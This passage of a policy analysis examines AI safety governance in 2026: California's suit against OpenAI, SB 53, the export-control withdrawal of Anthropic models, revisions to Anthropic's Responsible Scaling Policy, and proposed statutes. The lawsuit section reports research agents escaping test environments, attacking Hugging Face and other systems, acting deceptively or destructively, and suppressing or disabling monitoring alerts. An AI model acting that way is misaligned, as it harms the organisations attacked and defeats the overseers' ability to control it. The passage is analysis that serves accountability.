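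That is a stronger power than anything in SB 53, and Bonta could obtain it because OpenAI wanted something from him. Once the restructuring was complete, he had much less to bargain with. The agreement also binds only one company, and it works only if someone checks that the committee does its job. A coalition asked Bonta, in a letter published by the Economic Security Project, to evaluate whether the OpenAI Foundation was keeping its commitments closely enough to provide independent oversight. A power to stop releases may also do little about research models that OpenAI never meant to release, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

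### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

Bonta announced an investigation of that attack in September 2026 and subpoenaed OpenAI on September 30. On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the BBC thought it was the first suit by a US state over the incident.

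The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and carry out attacks on their own, and that they sometimes behaved deceptively or destructively to finish a task. It put safeguards in the models it released but deliberately left them out, or removed them, during experiments. The complaint also alleges that the testing environment was "flawed and exploitable", and that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state concludes that the attack was foreseeable.

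The complaint also alleges that agents got into databases of widely used code, public information websites and a foreign government's health records. It says they attacked OpenAI too and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

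The difference between 80 and 27 could badly damage OpenAI's claim to have been open, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what happened each time. A loss of control could be anything from a brief visit to a forbidden website to an attack on a hospital. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said most of the cases the company had identified were low severity, with little or no impact. The state also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about, which would make Pusateri's statement hard for the state to check.

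#### The two claims

The state's first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI made misleading assurances to customers and the public that it monitored its models well and tested them in secure sandboxes. The allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" supports this claim, because a company that describes its precautions while ignoring them misrepresents its conduct. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites OpenAI's later findings. In early October, the company reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research that found more capable models harder to supervise.

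Those findings weaken any claim that OpenAI's monitoring was reliable, but they don't show what the company knew when it gave its earlier assurances. OpenAI published the findings itself, and this kind of liability gives a company a reason to publish less of its research if it expects plaintiffs to cite it in a complaint.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old legal idea covering interference with rights a community shares, such as the use of a road or clean air. The state argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. At a press conference, Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies also may not build or test without proper safeguards if they can hurt people (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

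The nuisance claim looks harder to prove. Xinhua reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets at Hugging Face and that the platform found no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications affected. The intrusion was serious, but courts usually associate public nuisance with more widespread harm. The state's best argument is that the danger continues, since the claim is meant to end a hazard as well as punish past damage. OpenAI could answer that it has already made its test environments more isolated, tightened limits on internet access and added monitoring.

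#### What the state could win

The complaint asks for civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of money that OpenAI obtained improperly, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and orders to stop the practices and end the nuisance.

The method of counting violations could matter far more than the amount in the statute. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would come to $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI. But the state could ask the court to count misleading statements instead. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties over the misleading marketing of pelvic implants. The trial judge had set only $1,250 per violation but had counted individual pieces of marketing, which brought the total to more than 200,000 violations. If a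 court found that OpenAI had made misleading statements to 200,000 customers and counted each customer as a violation, the maximum would be $500 million for one defendant.

A court order could matter even more. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its tests from the internet or submit to outside monitoring, and could impose further fines for contempt if it disobeyed. The order would specify exactly what OpenAI must do, even though the laws behind it are very general.

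#### OpenAI's response and the status of the case

OpenAI disputes the suit. Pusateri said that it "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical reports, its cooperation with independent investigators and its stronger safeguards, and said that OpenAI would continue to work constructively with the Attorney General's office. According to the complaint, however, OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages.

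Other companies' models did break into outside systems, so OpenAI has a fair point about being the only defendant. But that doesn't answer the allegation that it misdescribed its own precautions, and wouldn't excuse OpenAI if it did. Still, if the state never looks into the other companies, they will learn that the chance of a lawsuit depends mostly on publicity. The Federal Trade Commission is conducting a broader inquiry that includes Anthropic and other laboratories, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Guardian's reporting. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls that case completely without merit.

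The state's case has barely started, and its claims remain allegations. A November 23 Reuters story, published by The Jerusalem Post as *California sues OpenAI over alleged AI safety failures*, still reported only the filing and Bonta's comments on it. It is too early to know whether the suit will change what OpenAI does. The company announced its new safeguards in August, before the formal investigation, so it would probably have adopted them without a lawsuit.

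#### Where SB 53 fits

Bonta didn't base either of his two named claims on SB 53. The complaint's introduction doesn't mention the law, even where it accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies, and press accounts of the suit describe the same two claims. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because a practice that violates another statute can count as "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law.

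He likely had several reasons for his choice. State officials had already concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack under SB 53. To prove that OpenAI had breached its framework, the state would have had to argue about phrases such as "appropriate safety mitigations". The state could have won at most $1 million per violation under SB 53, while under the general laws it can seek repayment, surrendered profits and court orders. The general laws also apply regardless of how much computing OpenAI used to train the models.

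The state has challenged OpenAI's safety practices under laws that don't mention AI, a year after passing SB 53, which was written for frontier developers. This is evidence against the idea that the most specific law constrains a company most. But SB 53 might have worked better if its definition of an incident had covered escapes and OpenAI's framework had contained firmer promises. The state would then have had a simpler case to prove, and OpenAI would have known in advance what it had to do.

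### Whether liability makes companies vaguer

The thinner documents that Anthropic and OpenAI wrote to comply with SB 53 fit the objection that enforceable promises lead companies to promise less. Suppose a specific clause in a framework brings a company a benefit *b*, such as the trust of customers or the goodwill of regulators. If the company thinks it might accidentally break the clause, the clause also brings an expected cost *c*, which includes fines, legal fees and bad publicity. The company will write the clause only if

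b > c.

A heavier penalty makes the company more careful to follow the clauses it has, but it also raises *c*, so the company writes fewer clauses. If a framework is entirely the company's choice, the second effect could outweigh the first.

A lawsuit based on internal policies, such as California's complaint, could lead a company to keep its employees' instructions vague as well as its public framework. That would be worse than having only a vague public framework, because engineers need clear instructions whether or not anyone can sue over them.

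A legislature can stop companies from leaving clauses out by setting minimum content. If every large developer must include a clause, a company can't reduce its liability by omitting it, and a heavier penalty only makes the company more careful. SB 53 does this to a very limited extent. It lists subjects that a framework must address, but a company can satisfy that list with one cautious paragraph on each. According to the California Assembly analysis, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose.

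The EU's code of practice goes further. A company that signs it has to define levels of risk in terms of what a model can do, make those levels measurable, and include at least one level that its model has not yet reached. The signer still chooses the levels, but it can't write only that it will keep risks "acceptable". A state could adopt a clause like this hypothetical one:

> For each dangerous capability listed in Annex C, a large frontier developer shall state the test result it will treat as showing the capability, the safeguards it will have in place before releasing such a model, and the officer who will confirm in writing that those safeguards are working.

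A company could still set its threshold at a test result that no model will ever reach. To prevent this, the state would need an official empowered to reject a framework, or outside auditors empowered to judge whether the thresholds make sense. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual outside audits, according to another California Assembly analysis, but those audits would only have assessed whether companies followed their own protocols, even if those protocols were weak.

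Minimum content requirements can become outdated like any other precise rule, and some companies will write nothing beyond them. Still, the objection supports adding such requirements more than it supports making frameworks voluntary again. A voluntary framework may contain more detail, but the company can ignore that detail whenever following it becomes expensive.

### Withdrawing a model without a published rule

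In June 2026, President Trump issued an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the federal government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so on paper a company could decline to take part.

On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6. A Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

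Export controls restrict which goods, software and technology American companies may provide to foreigners. The Commerce Department can apply them quickly because it can tell a single company that it needs a license without first publishing a rule for the whole industry. The department can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction and bar a violator from exporting. Individuals who willfully break the rules face up to 20 years in prison.

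In the deterrence condition, F was enormous and p was close to 1, since anyone could see whether Anthropic was still offering the models. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to keep them available, so this is an unusually clear case of constraint. A company that knows about such powers also has reason to take an informal request seriously, which may help explain OpenAI's decision on GPT-5.6. The voluntary order may therefore get much of its force from a different law.

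A power like this lets officials act within days and respond to a danger that no legislator thought to list. They don't have to wait for an injury, as they do under much of SB 53, or prove that a company misled anyone. If a model could help attackers shut down hospitals next week, a lawsuit afterward would come too late to prevent the harm.

It is much harder to tell whether the power made anyone safer in June. The government may have found a serious danger that Anthropic then fixed, or officials may have overreacted and changed their minds. The public can't compare the decision with any published standard, and The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) that the administration was withholding details of the testing framework.

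Unpredictability also weakens deterrence. A company responds to the *difference* that its own behavior makes to the chance of punishment. Let p₁ be the chance that officials pull its model if it cuts corners, and p₀ the chance that they do so even if it is careful. The company will take care when

(p₁ − p₀)F > G.

Suppose a withdrawal would cost the company $1 billion. If the chance of one is 30 percent for a careless company and 25 percent for a careful one, the company has a reason to spend up to $50 million on safety. If officials published their criteria and the careful company's chance fell to 5 percent, the same $1 billion loss would give it a reason to spend up to $250 million, five times as much.

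Uncertainty can make companies stay well clear of danger, particularly if executives fear a catastrophe for the company more than they value a modest gain. But an executive who doesn't know which safety measure will satisfy the government may decide that the company should put its effort into friendly relations with officials instead. An official could also use the power to punish a company for its politics or to help a rival, and without a published standard, this would be difficult to tell apart from an honest judgment about risk.

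Withdrawing a model can also harm customers who did nothing wrong. A hospital or bank that built its software around the model can lose access overnight. To guard against this, it may keep a second supplier ready, which is sensible but expensive, or switch to a model with downloadable weights, which no government can withdraw from computers that already hold them. If that model has weaker safeguards, the government ends up with less control over some of the risk.

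The government could publish the kinds of danger that justify a withdrawal order while keeping secret any test that might help an attacker. It could give the company written reasons within two days, let a judge review the evidence in private, and end the order after 30 days unless officials show that the danger remains. Those limits would have allowed the full 19-day withdrawal in June, and Anthropic would have learned what it had to fix.

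## Who can rewrite or suspend the rule

A company that finds its own promise too burdensome can usually change the wording and comply with the new version, rather than break the promise and risk a penalty. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to hold back any model whose risks it couldn't reduce to an acceptable level.

### The commitment problem

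In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a kidnapper who loses his nerve and wants to let his victim go, but fears that the victim will identify him to the police. The victim would gladly promise to keep quiet, but the kidnapper knows that the victim will have no reason to keep the promise once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to confess to an act that he could be blackmailed for, or to commit one in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then believe the promise, because he could reveal the secret if the victim talked.

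Being free to change a promise is a weakness for anyone who wants others to rely on it. Schelling makes the same point about the "right" of companies to be sued. Lawsuits hurt companies, but a company that nobody could sue would have trouble borrowing money.

A developer that promises to pause is in a similar position to the victim. It benefits from the promise early, by attracting staff and customers who care about safety and perhaps by encouraging rivals to promise the same. The sacrifice comes later, when it has a dangerous model that it could sell. If the developer can cancel the promise at will, the promise binds it only to the extent that cancelling would harm the developer.

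Suppose that a pause would cost a company *g* dollars a month and last *T* months. Cancelling the promise would cost it *x* in lost trust, and it would have to keep pausing through a notice period of *n* months. If it cares only about money, it will keep the promise when

T ≤ n + x/g.

If a pause costs the company $50 million a month and breaking it would lose $100 million worth of trust, the company would accept a pause of up to two months. If it had to give three months' notice before dropping the rule, it would accept up to five months. But Anthropic's original promise had no time limit, and a pause that depends on safeguards nobody yet knows how to build could last longer than that.

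Several mechanisms make a promise harder to cancel. The last column shows how far each applies to version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in July 2026.

| Device | How it raises the cost | Anthropic's RSP |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The company must keep the promise while staff, customers and regulators react | None. Anthropic publishes a new version on or before the day it takes effect |
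| Outside consent | Someone who gains nothing from the change can refuse it | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
| Published reasons | A poor excuse embarrasses the company | Anthropic records the differences in a change log |
| Contract | The other party can sue | None in the policy |
| Law | An official can seek a penalty | Anthropic handles its duties under SB 53 in a separate document |

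The trust can object to a change, but the policy gives it no power to block one. Even a veto might not be final, since Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if they have the employees' support. OpenAI's agreement with California over its restructuring is harder to escape, because OpenAI can't release itself from a contract with the state.

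### How the promise changed before 2026

The 2023 announcement of the first RSP, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describes Anthropic as having "formally committed" to the policy. The company promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund explain that this version had a very narrow escape clause. Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would first consult governments and would make its case publicly as far as possible.

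In October 2024 Anthropic restated the promise as its "core commitment" but widened the exception. It could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case it would put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. This exception is much more likely to apply than one limited to a bad actor on the brink of causing a catastrophe, because competitors with weaker safeguards are common.

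On March 31, 2025, shortly before it first had to apply its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under that promise, it would have needed ASL-4 tests by the time it had an ASL-3 model, which it released less than two months later. Anthropic explained that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

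Anthropic made the other change, the exemption for insiders, on May 14, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. In its version log, Anthropic described the change as a "minor revision" to a footnote. But after the change, Anthropic's security no longer had to stop theft of the model by a skilled engineer who wanted money, or by an unskilled employee whom a foreign government had bribed.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opens by describing the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of causing catastrophe without adequate safeguards. Six weeks later, Anthropic repeated that sentence word for word in version 2.2 but reduced the security required to keep the promise. A reader who followed only the main promise would have missed the change. It isn't public whether Anthropic could have met the older standard by May 22, so outsiders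 can't tell whether the amendment let it avoid a delay.

### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company removed that opening sentence and, with it, the implied promise to pause alone. It also removed or weakened several duties that would have applied to more capable models:

- Anthropic had named safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. It now names them only for the next one.
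- It had promised a written case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to acceptable levels once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher. It dropped both that threshold and that duty.
- It had promised security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves at higher levels of capability. This is now a recommendation to the industry.

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, but Williams and Freund say the new policy changed the starting point for future safeguards. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors did less. It now starts with weaker ones and promises more only if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

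Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which means one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
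| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close and has weak safeguards | No delay |
| It can't tell how close or how safe its competitors are | No delay |

The promises apply where a delay would hurt Anthropic least. A company far ahead can wait without losing its place, and a company whose rivals are all careful risks less by being careful too. Anthropic has promised nothing for a close race against a careless rival, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The bottom row may matter most in practice, because developers keep much of their safety work secret. Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to know which situation it is in.

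A model that crosses only a biological threshold doesn't trigger either promise. Anthropic does promise to maintain its ASL-3 protections for such a model whatever its competitors do, but Williams and Freund find it unclear whether the company would pause if it couldn't maintain those protections.

Anthropic added a sentence about pausing in later revisions. In version 3.4, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the two promises don't cover. Any company is already free to consider a pause, so the sentence adds no duty, though staff could quote it to an executive who refused to discuss pausing.

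### What Anthropic added

The rewrite introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals with target dates. Anthropic calls them "not hard commitments but rather public goals" and promises to report its progress. The company can change the goals but will "strive to avoid" making a goal easier simply because the company failed to meet it.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an archive of finished goals, includes one that the company both set and judged. In February it set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It aimed to do this by January 1, 2027, and had "moderate confidence" of success. It built an automated system, compared the results with bounties it had run between April and September, and declared the goal complete on October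 6. The goal was specific, with a test and a deadline, but Anthropic also chose the test, and a company that sets its own goals will tend to choose ones it can reach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes a newer goal of publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development. Anthropic can meet that goal without slowing its own development.

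The Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months, are a stronger addition. The company must state the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If it goes ahead partly because other developers' models are just as dangerous, it must also analyze those competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation, so it can't quietly lower its standards to match a rival's.

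Anthropic has since strengthened one check on these reports and weakened another. An April revision let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July the company stopped promising the fully unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and promised it to at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic had good security reasons for this, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

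### Whether Anthropic broke its word

Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was competition. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its influence over safety research and policy. In its February post, Anthropic added that ambiguous test results had weakened the public case for action, that politicians had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet the highest security requirements alone. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that its models had not crossed the thresholds. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

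Critics reply that a promise to put safety ahead of competition is worthless if competition is reason enough to withdraw it. In the comments on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic recalls years of conversations with Anthropic's employees, none of whom said that the policy depended on other companies adopting similar ones. The critic thinks the policy was plainly presented as unconditional and calls the change to a conditional policy "massive".

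Anthropic didn't rely on an escape clause, although every version of the policy had one, which is the best defense against this charge. The 2023 clause didn't cover ordinary competition. The 2024 clause was broader, but Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, a careful developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". It instead used its general power to amend the policy, which required the board's approval but no emergency, reckless competitor or appeal to the government. Strict conditions on an escape clause do little if the company can delete the promise without meeting them.

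Anthropic withdrew the promise openly, under its own procedure, and before any finding had obliged it to pause, so it didn't breach the promise as written. People who joined the company or praised it because of the promise still have a fair complaint. Williams and Freund note that many readers took the promise to be binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the escape clause when the time came, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the third, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. They worry that other companies will copy the retreat but not the Risk Reports. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could have kept whatever its rivals did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing very capable models.

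Anthropic could also have replaced its open-ended promise with a limited one, such as a pause of up to three months that only the trust could lift. A company can believably promise a short pause even when it can't believably promise an indefinite one. Three months might not have been enough to make a dangerous model safe, but it would have given governments and other developers time to respond.

### The threshold that Anthropic met in November

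The new text was soon tested. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's planned share sale. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. On November 2 it added that it had missed such an acceleration before, and that it might "imminently meet" its threshold for automated research, though it had not found that any current model exceeded that threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

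A company meets this threshold when AI doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two years used to. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain, so a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in one year. Anthropic had revised the definition in April and again in July. The July revision excludes cases in which AI makes progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall pace is steady or falling. METR thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold that month.

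The pre-2026 policy would have required far stronger safeguards for a model at this level, or else a pause. Under the current policy, Anthropic plans ambitious security research at this stage, along with central logs of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and Risk Reports with outside review, but none of these obliges it to wait. The two remaining promises to delay probably don't apply either, because Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that OpenAI and Google are far behind, or strong evidence that every close rival has contained the risk.

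The wording also leaves unclear which model, if any, now triggers Anthropic's promises to delay and one of its requirements for outside review. Both depend on the term "highly capable," which Anthropic defines as a property of a model. But Anthropic found that it had met the threshold as a company, while judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not.

Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on November 30 announcing that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the essay also disclosed a delay in training. These steps went further than Mowshowitz expected in October, when he concluded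 from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier AI development on its own.

The pause complicates the critics' case because, nine months after deleting its promise, Anthropic did something close to what the promise was for. But Anthropic chose the pause and can end it whenever a competitor's release puts the company at a disadvantage. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's recent actions as first steps that "we hope to formalize over time". Until that happens, the pause is evidence of Anthropic's intentions because the company gives something up by waiting, but no text prevents it from resuming tomorrow.

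Formalizing it would mean amending the RSP again. According to IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), the November 2 prospectus says Anthropic is considering a revision to keep humans in control of developing frontier models. Anthropic removed its pause promise by amending the policy, and it could add a better one the same way.

### The six questions before and after the rewrite

| Question | Before February 2026 | Version 3.4 | Change |
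|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Anthropic | Anthropic, with separate recommendations for the industry | Clearer, since readers can see which duties are Anthropic's own |
| What sets off the duty? | A model crosses a capability threshold | For a delay, a crossed threshold plus evidence about competitors | Worse for delays |
| What must it do? | Add safeguards or stop | Keep ASL-3 protections, pursue goals and report; stop only in two situations | Worse |
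| How can outsiders check? | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports, with outside review in some cases | Better |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Reputation | About the same |
| Who can change it? | The board, after consulting the trust | The same | The same |

Anthropic replaced a duty to act with a duty to explain its reasoning. The explanations are useful, because METR could find weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning only because the company had written it down. But the policy improved most in how compliance is checked, and compliance now mainly means publishing reasons. The revised policy kept the same amendment rule, even though that rule had just allowed Anthropic to remove its most demanding promise.

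### Escape clauses in three companies' frameworks

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also allow themselves to do less if competitors do less. Their clauses differ in how much the company must do first.

| Framework | What lets the company do less | Who decides | Whom it must tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency | Anthropic, after consulting governments | Governments, and the public as far as possible |
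| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic | The US government, as part of a case for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A close rival has weak safeguards, or the evidence is unclear | The chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and trust if the case rests heavily on rivals' risks | Readers of the next Risk Report, if it relied on that argument |
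| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI's leadership | The public |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | Not specified | Not specified |

OpenAI's clause in the *Preparedness Framework* is the most carefully drafted. Before lowering its safeguards in response to a rival, the company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge it publicly. It must also stay more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Google DeepMind wrote only that its adoption of the protocols in its framework may depend on what others do. An outsider couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had invoked that exception or ignored its framework.

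None of the companies lets an outsider make the final decision on whether a rival counts as careless. Each would judge its competitor's safeguards itself, often from limited evidence, and would save money if it found the competitor careless.

Even a well-drafted clause can weaken safeguards across the industry. Suppose three companies' filters stop 99, 97 and 60 percent of dangerous requests. Under a clause like OpenAI's, the first two could both drop to 61 percent and still be more protective than the third. Each could argue that it had added little risk, because a malicious user could already go to the company with the weakest filters. If the third company then improved its filters to 90 percent, it would be the safest of the three. A better clause would let a company reduce only the safeguard that the rival's conduct had made pointless, and would require the company to restore it within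 a fixed time after the rival improved.

### How the law treats changes

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year and update it as appropriate. If the developer makes a material change, it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. This requirement slightly discourages developers from weakening their frameworks, but no official has to approve the change or find the justification convincing.

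The deadline also runs from the date of the change, so a company could amend its framework on Monday, release a model on Tuesday that the old version would have held back, and tell the public four weeks later. The law doesn't make clear which version the company has to follow in the meantime, so a cautious lawyer would advise publishing first. Signers of the EU's code of practice have only five business days after confirming an updated framework to give it to the AI Office.

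These rules cover only the document that a company uses to comply with the law. Anthropic does not use its RSP to comply with SB 53, so it could delete the promise to pause without having to give California a justification, though it published one.

A statute is much harder to change. To remove a duty from SB 53, a company would have to persuade both houses of California's legislature and the governor, in public and against organized opposition. A company can still have influence. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a clause on distilled models, then removed the clause before the act took effect, and Congress could override state laws. But a developer can't suspend a statute in the week before a release, when it would be most tempted to.

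The difficulty of changing a law also makes its mistakes hard to correct. California's definition of a critical safety incident did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. Even OpenAI asked for a broader rule, but months later the definition appeared to be unchanged. A company could have corrected a similar flaw in its own framework in an afternoon.

### Stability against correction

Anthropic has revised the RSP eight times in less than three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some of those revisions fixed problems. The first policy required a full set of evaluations every three months, and Anthropic once finished three days late because its staff were improving the tests. Anthropic concluded that the short interval led to rushed work and extended it to six months. It also rewrote the threshold for automated research twice, because first readers and then its own staff found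 cases the earlier wording handled badly. If each change had needed a legislature's consent, Anthropic would still be running tests it knew to be poor.

A rule could allow such corrections while making it harder for a company to weaken its framework. The company could strengthen the framework at once, but weakening it would require 90 days' notice and the consent of a body with no financial interest in the release. The weaker version would also not apply to any model the company had already begun to test.

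That last condition would probably have mattered twice at Anthropic, when it added the insider exemption before Claude Opus 4 and when it changed the wording on novel biological weapons before Mythos 5. Both changes may have been right, but Anthropic would have had to judge each model by the old wording, wait, or convince somebody outside the company that the old wording was a mistake.

A company will be slower to make a promise if it can't easily withdraw it, just as it would be if it faced possible fines. A developer in 2023 might never have published a promise to pause if it had needed a regulator's consent to amend it. Time limits would reduce this problem. If a promise expired after two years unless renewed, a company could accept a strict amendment rule without binding itself to a view of the technology that might soon be outdated.

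Somebody also has to decide which changes weaken a framework. Companies tend to call their amendments clarifications, and at Anthropic an employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, interprets the policy. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would be a better judge of whether a change weakens the policy, though it would not be fully independent if the founders can overrule it.

California could do part of this with a small amendment to SB 53. If the law required a company to publish its justification 30 days before weakening its framework, instead of up to 30 days afterward, the Attorney General, the company's staff and its customers would have time to object while the old version was still in force.

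## Four proposals not yet in force, tested clause by clause

A notice period would be a small fix to SB 53. Since September 2026, officials, lawmakers and one of the largest developers have proposed four much bigger changes, none of which is in force.

- **The California report.** On November 18, the state's Government Operations Agency recommended state safety standards, a power to shut models down in an emergency, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems build more capable successors.
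- **The "speed limits" bill.** On December 7, State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. The nickname appears in the headline of CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.
- **The OpenAI proposal.** On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.
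- **The lawmakers' call.** On September 3, five state lawmakers, including Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, urged developers to negotiate a slower pace among themselves.

| Question | California report | "Speed limits" bill | OpenAI proposal | Lawmakers' call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Nobody yet; the standards would cover all AI companies | Five leading developers, not yet named | Developers that agree to it | Nobody |
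| What sets off the duty? | For a shutdown, an emergency | Being one of the five, or perhaps an official finding | Reaching a limit that nobody has set | Nothing; it asks for action "immediately" |
| What must be done? | Meet state standards, undergo testing, shut down when ordered | Report monthly, keep RSI under a share of computing power, wait before using new models to train others | Stop at the limit until safeguards are good enough | Negotiate a pacing agreement |
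| How can outsiders check? | Independent testing at every stage | Independent evaluators verify the reports | Developers check each other's safety claims | Third parties verify the agreement |
| What does a breach cost? | Not stated | Not stated in public accounts | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who can change it? | The legislature, if it enacts the ideas | The legislature; an emergency office adjusts the limits quarterly | The developers | The developers |

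All four proposals include some kind of outside check, but none specifies a penalty for a breach. Early proposals normally omit penalties, though developers have most reason to contest them later.

### California's recommendations

The agency wrote its report under an executive order from Governor Newsom and consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield. Some of the report's main ideas resemble those in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed two years earlier. That bill would have required outside audits and, as Mission Local notes, would have made companies maintain a kill switch.

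In the Governor of California's summary, the state would set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". This would close several gaps in SB 53. For example, a start-up with a dangerous distilled model and no revenue would have duties from its first day. But "all AI companies", read literally, also includes a three-person firm that sells appointment software for dentists. The legislature would probably have to restore a threshold, and would then face the same arguments about computing power and revenue again.

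The shutdown power is the most forceful part of the report. Companies would have to write protocols for containing their models and have somebody verify them. The state could also order an immediate shutdown "in an emergency". The summary doesn't define an emergency, but that matters less than it would in a company's own promise, because the state decides whether there is one. The Commerce Department's action in June showed that officials with a loosely worded power can get a model withdrawn quickly.

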